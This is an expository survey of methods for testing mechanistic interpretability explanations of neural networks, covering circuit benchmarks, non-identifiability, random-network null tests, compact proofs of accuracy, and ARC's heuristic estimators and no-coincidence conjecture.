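Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on an open competition that used the benchmark. Four teams entered ten methods. One team recomputed the importance of each connection on resampled data and dropped connections that seemed helpful in some samples and harmful in others. This worked very well on the indirect-object task but badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, as the circuit-model distances show:

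| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Dropping unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

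These scores measure how well a circuit imitates the network. They don't show that it is the right circuit, and nobody knows the right circuit for these models. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a model to contain a known circuit. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so guessing would score about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81. Patching each connection scored only 0.28, possibly because they could only run it on fewer examples, or because the effects of removing connections one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together.

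The other track tests claims about what activations represent. In 17 + 25, adding the last digits produces a carry of 1, while 30 + 47 produces none. If a model stores the carry somewhere, inserting the value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1, DAS averaged an IIA of 54% across layers and reached 65% in the best layer. Mueller and colleagues see this as only a faint sign of success, and they put the results for another model, Gemma-2, at chance. These models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice question, DAS averaged 94% in Llama-3.1 and reached 100% in the best layer. These figures exclude every example the model got wrong, so they don't test explanations of its mistakes.

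In the 2025 competition, one team improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions. On a task about cities, this raised the average IIA for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find variables that the model doesn't contain.

### Many explanations for one network

A high score would mean less if many incompatible explanations could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. An average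 of 536 interpretations were consistent with each circuit's activations, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different formulas for XOR and searching the network for groups of units that matched each formula's intermediate steps with an IIA of 1. They found 159 such matches, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

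The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because a circuit counts as new if it differs from another by a single harmless connection. But two different formulas for the same network do disagree about how it works. Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that this need not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison supports the reply only when the explanations agree on everything of interest. Explanations that fit the same test data can differ on new inputs, which are often why people want an explanation.

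*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the problem in statistical terms. Let q be a question about the network, such as what it would output after a certain intervention, and let μ be the distribution from which researchers draw these questions. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E over q drawn from μ [D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The problem is identifiable if exactly one of the explanations under consideration has the lowest error. IIA is 1 − L for one particular choice of questions and D.

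In the network with two copies of X, the explanations that use A alone, B alone, and both A and B all have zero error when tested only on the network's output for each X. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, which simplicity cannot break because the two are interchangeable. Interventions can distinguish the explanations. If X is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the network returns 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. A similar intervention on B rules out A alone, so only the explanation with both units remains. Adding tests never increases the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

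### Matching any algorithm to any network

Restricting the alignment is just as important as choosing the interventions. DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves that task, under fairly mild assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and each possible output must be reachable from some activations in every layer. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

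Roughly, if every input has its own pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated alignment map can recover the input from the pattern. A researcher can then set the activations to values that make the network give the output the algorithm requires, but the alignment map is performing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether gradient descent can find such maps in practice. On Geiger and colleagues' task of comparing pairs, their most flexible maps achieved an IIA above 80% in a network with random weights. They also tried the indirect-object task with Pythia, a family of language models for which every stage of training is available. The hypothesised algorithm picks the answer by checking the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which cannot do the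 task. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, a linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. This suggests that the map was detecting something the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn part of the task. They would also miss any information stored non-linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some information this way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and offer no general rule for how flexible a map should be.

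Testing on new cases helps more because it exposes a map that has only memorised its training examples, though it cannot rule out every map that computes the answer itself. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. MIB's private test set also uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

### Explanations of random networks

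*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance. The equivalent test for AI is to apply an interpretability method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether the method still finds an explanation. Feature attribution, circuit discovery and causal abstraction have all found explanations in such networks.

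The proposed remedy is a null model, a network that lacks the mechanism in question but is otherwise similar. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that the trained network's score would be unusual for a random network. Twenty random networks are enough for p to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

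The paper tries this test on probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations. Probes don't involve intervention, but the same test works for circuits. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and survives random processing.

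The earlier claim that language models represent the locations of places holds up better. In a Pythia model, a probe on the initial word representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing these representations through random layers reduced the figure to 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the gap between the trained and random versions was far too large to be due to chance. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what its word representations contained, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

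Comparing a trained network with random networks can show that a result is spurious, but not which of two explanations is correct when both fit the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also recommends reporting the uncertainty of each score and, when several explanations fit equally well, reporting all of them. Asiaee proposes "anytime-valid" evaluations of causal claims, meaning that the tests remain reliable even if researchers check the results repeatedly and choose when to stop.

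Even with better statistics, an intervention test covers only the inputs that researchers sample. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1000 · ReLU(x − 5), the first two units would appear to be the complete circuit unless researchers tested an input above 5. A proof that covers every input would avoid this problem.

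## Judging an explanation by the proof it makes possible

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, we can prove how accurate it is by running it on all of them and counting the right answers. This gives an exact result without any understanding of the network, but it soon requires too much computation to be practical. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose judging an explanation by how much it improves on this method. A good explanation should let us prove that the network is highly accurate with far less computation.

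### Tightness and length

The theorem to prove has the form

b ≤ E over inputs t [score of the network's answer to t]

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the right-hand side is the network's accuracy, and b is a guaranteed minimum. The tightness of the bound is b divided by the true accuracy, so the best possible value is 1. A bound of 0 is vacuous, since no accuracy can be lower.

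Each proof has two parts. A program reads the weights and calculates b, and a mathematical argument shows that the program never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and applies to every network of the same design, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs, and it doesn't include the time spent finding the explanation.

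Proving that a network's accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Checking half the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%, provided that the network gets them all right, and checking every input gives the exact figure. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, Jason Gross described this straight-line relationship between work and bound as the baseline for a proof that contains no understanding. To beat it, an explanation has to make it possible to prove a better bound with the same amount of work.

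An ordinary ablation test sets the unexplained parts of a network to zero or to their averages. A proof must instead cover the worst case, in which those parts do as much harm as they can. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation".

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way of grading explanations. Such grades could be used in automated interpretability, among other things. When a language model labels another model's neurons, researchers can't easily tell how far to trust the labels, but anyone can check a proof and measure its length.

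### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head divides its attention among the four numbers in shares that add up to 1. One group of weights (the QK circuit) sets these shares, and another (the OV circuit) determines how attending to a number affects the 64 output scores. A direct path also carries the last number to the output without going through the head, but it has little effect. Gross and colleagues found that increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the others, by about 3.4, and that the head copies what it attends to. Given 12, 40, 7 and 39, it puts about 77% of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39,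 so 40 gets the highest score.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and checking them all takes about a minute. Each extra number in the list multiplies the inputs to check by 64, so a list of twenty would have nearly 10²⁹ times as many.

A much shorter proof uses little more than the fact that the head takes a weighted average. For a given largest number and last number, the worst case repeats the most harmful number in all the other positions. The program therefore has to consider at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers. This proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every input, and it still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

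Still shorter proofs bound the parts of the network separately. Instead of working out the direct path's effect for each combination, for example, the program can find its most harmful effect once and assume that it always occurs. This is cheap, but it may combine worst cases that never happen together. Suppose one part contributes 0 or 10 depending on some number y, and another contributes 0 or −10 depending on the same y, so that they always cancel. The true minimum of their sum is 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. That doubled the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer:

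| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Bound parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Bound parts separately, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Reduce attention to its main pattern and bound the rest | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Same, with a cheaper bound on the rest | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

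The last column measures how much the proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour after granting the proof's assumptions about its structure. A proof that checks every input assumes nothing about the structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ values.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shorter kind, and tested the approach on another 604 networks with lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which the researchers take as suggestive evidence that short proofs require understanding. Some of this correlation is built in, because a program that ignores a network's structure has to check more cases. A comparison between networks is more informative. Some proofs treat attention as a single pattern that depends only on the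 size of each number. These proofs gave tighter bounds in networks where that description was more accurate, even though the proofs were equally long. But Gross and colleagues say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

### Adding numbers on a circle

These transformers had no MLP, and MLPs are harder to explain. A standard test case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer with an MLP does this:

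1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It adds the two angles using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is right.
4. It adds up the results for several frequencies.

At a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number one above it would score about −2.

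The evidence for this account was strong. Waves of this form explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, but they had described the MLP's inputs and outputs without explaining how its ReLU units turn one into the other.

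*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) filled this gap for a similar network that adds modulo 59. This network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point at half the required angle, w(a + b)/2, so the MLP has to double the angle. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every pair of inputs, which by the standard of compact proofs explains nothing about how the MLP works.

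Yip and colleagues found that most units respond mainly to one frequency, each with its own offset φ, and that a unit's effect on the output has an offset of 2φ. Added together, the units approximate an integral:

∫ from −π to π of ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

Each unit supplies one rectangle under the curve. The formula holds because substituting u = φ + w(a + b)/2 turns the integral into cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos(u)cos(2u) from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3. The inputs and the answer are now outside the integral, so one calculation involving the ReLU covers every case.

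The curve can only be so steep, so a program can bound the error of each rectangle from its position and width. Adding up these bounds takes time proportional to the number of units, and the result holds for all inputs at once. For the network's four main frequencies, the proved bounds on the error were 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. In other trained networks that fit the explanation, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method. The explanation therefore allows a tighter bound, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to show the way errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel without much more computation.

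Yip and colleagues also found a mechanism that earlier accounts had missed. The network's output scores looked more like those of Nanda and colleagues' algorithm than those expected from averaging points on the circle. Averaging should struggle with two points on opposite sides, because their average lies near the centre, where the angle is hard to read, a weakness that Nanda and colleagues' algorithm doesn't have. Yip and colleagues traced the resemblance to a second, weaker signal in most units, at twice their main frequency, which favours the right answer in just these cases.

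*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a later study of two-layer networks, supports part of this picture. It reports that trained networks still add perfectly when researchers replace ReLU with various other functions, as long as these have a suitable even part, meaning a part that has the same value at x and −x. For ReLU, the even part is |x|/2, which also does the angle-doubling in Yip and colleagues' account.

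### What failed proofs revealed

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of elements that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single one, and researchers have trained networks with one hidden layer to predict which one.

Two explanations of these networks already existed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that a network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices using its ReLU units. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that each unit instead divides the elements into blocks, called cosets, and treats all members of a block alike.

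Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn such explanations into proofs. Their verifier program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, then calculates how far that network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other, and how much the real network's scores could differ. If the right answer leads by 10 and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also be right. A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because the verifier bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real weights.

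Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. The matrix explanation was no more useful, because it left the ReLU computation as a black box.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues therefore looked for more structure. They found that each unit corresponds to a pair of points from a small set, and that every rearrangement only shuffles the points within that set. A common set has five points, which gives 25 pairs. If the network has a unit for every pair, its score for a candidate answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. The verifier can then determine the idealised network's accuracy on all 14,400 inputs from a single run. Using this explanation, the verifier proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. The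 explanation also accounts for an unexplained result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The less common type needs at least 100 units instead of 25.

For about half the networks, the new explanation also gave no guarantee. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined the networks and found that 45 of the 100 didn't fit the explanation, for example because they had no unit for some of the pairs. All 100 had the regularities described in the two earlier papers, so checking for those regularities would not have revealed the problem.

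Interventions had not revealed it either. Stander and colleagues had run several that supported the coset explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results again favoured the explanation.

However, a failed proof doesn't refute the explanation it was based on. The cosets are real, and a better program might use them to prove more. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any causal-mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. But someone has to translate the informal explanation into a verifier, so a low score could always be the result of a poor translation.

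### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to extending these proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. In the largest-of-four networks, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Subtracting the main pattern from each matrix leaves a small remainder that looks random. These remainders have little effect in practice, but a short proof has to establish this without multiplying everything out.

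Suppose we add 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1. But a proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can show that the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each matrix separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound trivial. They suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up.

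Multiplying the matrices out is feasible in a network without an MLP. It no longer works when there are non-linear functions between the matrices, because the effect of an error then depends on which units are active. Gross told Filan that he was advising projects to retrain networks to shrink the noise. Retraining would not remove interference from parts of the network that are useful for other tasks. Random directions in a high-dimensional space barely overlap, but confirming this for a particular set requires comparing every pair.

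### Proofs for larger networks

A further difficulty is that researchers have had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a paper on which Gross is a corresponding author, outlines a way to automate them. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activations in all layers of a model using a small selection from a long list of features. The proof treats this description as correct and then bounds the error. If εₗ is the error bound after layer l, Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and eₗ is the new error at that layer, then

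εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + eₗ

If each of ten layers can triple an error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 590. The paper gets useful bounds for individual MLP layers of a small story-writing model, but no useful bounds for the whole model.

The proof is short only if features can be treated one at a time, so part of eₗ comes from features that affect the same unit at once. The paper turns this part into a training penalty. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature input to a unit, and the penalty raises this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. This should make later proofs easier, though it doesn't stop errors from growing between layers.

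Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove narrower claims in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They search image models for circuits that provably agree with the full network, to within a set tolerance, throughout a region around each test image. To prove the agreement, they combine the circuit and the network into one larger network and run an existing verification program on it. By contrast, circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

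Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar tools to the replacement networks that researchers use to read features from language models. In GPT-2, they bound how far a replacement can differ from the original layer when someone swaps words for synonyms. The gap was large, particularly in later layers. Retraining one replacement with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to survive the swaps. The verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so they construct a separate set of possible activations for each layer.

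Two other projects get closer to whole language models by proving weaker results. *BlockCert* (2025) uses the proof-checking language Lean to verify a theorem about how errors in separate blocks of a model combine. For TinyLlama, however, the block errors are measured, so the result doesn't cover untested inputs. In a model of GPT-2's size, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces a mechanism for handling quotation marks with a short symbolic program and verifies the result on 1,280 prompts. The proof applies to the modified model, not to GPT-2 itself.

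Gross and colleagues also suggest getting around structureless noise by replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Gross told Filan that one way to do this is to prove what one can about the structured parts of a network and estimate the rest by treating it as random. This is how he personally understands heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it. He added that the Alignment Research Center, which develops such arguments and funded the original work on compact proofs, sees them quite differently.

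## Whether every regularity in a network has an explanation

Compact proofs lose accuracy because they must allow for the worst case in everything they leave unexplained. Heuristic arguments instead treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes Gabriel Wu's heuristic analysis of the largest-of-four network that Gross and colleagues studied. The analysis roughly follows one of their proofs but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

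An estimate of this kind can be badly wrong if a connection goes unnoticed. The approach therefore depends on there being a connection to notice whenever the default estimate fails. ARC believes there always is one, and has tried to state this as a precise conjecture.

### Estimating the number of twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many of them. In September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su used an OpenAI model to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, but he told Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture was still a long way off.

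Estimating how many twin primes there are is much easier. A number close to x is prime with probability of about 1/ln x. If we know nothing about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, we can treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/ln²x. This default is the presumption of independence. For averages, it is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

The number of twin prime pairs up to N should then be roughly N/ln²N. Adding up 1/ln²x for every x up to 100 million, which is a little more accurate, gives about 334,000 pairs.

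We can then improve the estimate by accounting for connections between x and x + 2. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. If the two numbers were independent, the probability that neither is a multiple of 3 would be 4/9, but it is actually 1/3, so we multiply by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes get closer and closer to 1. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by 32%, to about 440,400. The actual number of pairs is 440,312.

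The same default fails for pairs of consecutive numbers. It again gives about N/ln²N pairs of primes, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2022 paper uses both examples, therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, as when we expect about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100 but wouldn't be surprised to find none. The other is defeasibility, the possibility that someone will point out a connection that overturns the estimate. A heuristic probability of 1 doesn't account for this possibility.

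To see how widely heuristic arguments apply, Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition of a heuristic argument it is hard to tell how often one could argue just as convincingly for a false claim.

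### A program that weighs arguments

A formal definition would let a computer evaluate heuristic arguments, much as proof checkers evaluate proofs. Christiano and colleagues call such a program a heuristic estimator. Given an expression Y and a set of arguments Π, it returns a best guess at Y's value, G(Y | Π). It doesn't have to find the arguments itself. It accepts several at once because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, doesn't settle the question, and another may support the opposite conclusion.

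One requirement is linearity, which means that the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates. An estimator that returns the midpoint between the best provable lower and upper bounds can fail this requirement. For example, A and B might each be 0 or 1, but be defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator then returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its estimates add up to 2. But one of the four products is always 1 and the others are 0, so the true total is 1. Christiano and colleagues listed six desirable properties in 2022 and knew of no estimator that had them all.

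Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any roots, we can treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

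Before seeing the first proof, the estimator shouldn't expect its estimate to rise or fall. If it had grounds to expect a rise, it should have started higher. The corresponding formula is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π. This mirrors the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. It doesn't require every argument to improve the estimate. In the example, the first proof moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true total of 78.

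A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimated error to be uncorrelated with any other estimate based on some or all of the same arguments. Otherwise, adding a multiple of that estimate would give a better answer.

Both conditions concern the program's estimates of its own output, so a program could satisfy the law of iterated expectations by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning whatever the law requires, even if it estimated everything else badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered accuracy, which requires the errors to average out over a known distribution of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. Accuracy is harder to fake but can be hard to achieve. For one basic problem, estimating the expected product of correlated normal variables, they proved that computing an accurate linear estimate is #P-hard, which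 means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

### Counting surprise in bits

These conditions are tests for an estimator. To grade an explanation, ARC proposed surprise accounting in 2024:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The surprise of the explanation counts how many things about it happened to work out, and the surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. They play the same roles as the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but unlike those, they share a unit, so we can add them.

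ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit combines the same eight inputs through a tree of seven AND or OR gates, and a last gate combines the two halves. NOT gates on some of the wires reverse the signal. The circuit looks random, yet it returns "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
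|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, we treat each output as a coin flip, so describing all the outputs takes 256 bits. If we notice that the last gate is an OR, specifying this takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate returns "true" for three of its four possible inputs, so each output now has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

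The NOT gates also follow a pattern. The two halves have 15 pairs of corresponding wires. In each of the eight pairs closest to the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate, and in each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. This pattern takes another 15 bits. It implies that the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125 at the last gate, which raises the probability of "true" from 75% to 78.125%, and the total barely changes.

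The main gain comes from noticing that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. Specifying this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, which relate AND and OR through NOT, the two halves then always give opposite outputs. One of them must be true, so the last gate must return "true", and no surprise remains.

We can also use the total of 23 bits to decide when to stop looking for explanations. ARC made this circuit by choosing one half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the two with an OR. That fixed 23 choices that would otherwise have been random, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

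Surprise accounting also applies to memorisation. If a network has memorised random labels for 1,000 images, with ten possible labels, a list of the labels takes about 3,322 bits to write down and leaves no surprise. Without an explanation, the surprise is about 3,322 bits, so the total is the same. Since nothing gives a lower total, ARC would accept the list. If the network has instead learned a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule should have a lower total.

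The numbers depend on which alternatives we compare the circuit with. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, but 4 bits if the designer could have used any of the 16 possible two-input gates. The alternatives are much less clear for a trained network. ARC hoped to train explanations by gradient descent to minimise total surprise, but it now judges them mainly by whether they help an estimator match random sampling.

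### Outrageous coincidences

The circuit had an explanation because ARC built one into it. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), the mathematician Timothy Gowers argues for a similar but more general idea, the no-coincidence principle: if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it.

Gowers uses the principle to explain why mathematicians are confident that the digits of π are evenly distributed, although nobody can prove it. If the digit 7 stopped appearing at some point, there would have to be a reason, and almost all the kinds of reason Gowers can imagine would have shown up in the first million digits. Mathematicians have calculated trillions of digits without finding any sign of bias.

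A coincidence that does occur is that e raised to the power π√163 equals

262537412640768743.99999999999925...

There is no obvious reason why a number built from e, π and a square root should be this close to a whole number, but number theory explains it. The number is the sum of a series that begins with 640320³ + 744, and all the remaining terms are tiny.

Ordinary coincidences don't need explaining. For example, Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million, and got 1,006,441, which is prime, although only about 7% of numbers of that size are. Hilton gives a rule for telling such coincidences from those that do need explaining. With 10 bits we can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, we should expect about ten to occur for no reason. Only a much higher number would need explaining. Hilton hopes that counting bits can replace the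 mathematical taste Gowers relies on to decide which statements are natural.

A reason in Gowers's sense doesn't have to be a proof, and a proof may not explain much about why a result is true. The Riemann hypothesis, on which Winer's estimate for numbers with an even number of prime factors partly relied, was proved in November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain it.

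Gowers also suggests that larger coincidences tend to be easier to explain. This matters to ARC because it needs short explanations. His evidence is mathematical experience, however, and mathematicians mostly study simple, natural objects, unlike a network with a trillion weights. There may also be exceptions within mathematics. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, mentions the Hadamard conjecture, which says that a square grid of any size divisible by 4 can be filled with 1 and −1 so that every two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but the researchers at ARC could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi says this effectively commits ARC to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

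### A conjecture about circuits

Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center, states a version of the principle precise enough to be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits, in which no gate loses information, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. It has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

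The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is an algorithm V which reads C and a string π, called advice, runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

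To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, take n = 20, so that the circuit has 60 bits. About 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a chance of about one in a million of also ending in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million cases. In general, the probability of finding none is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

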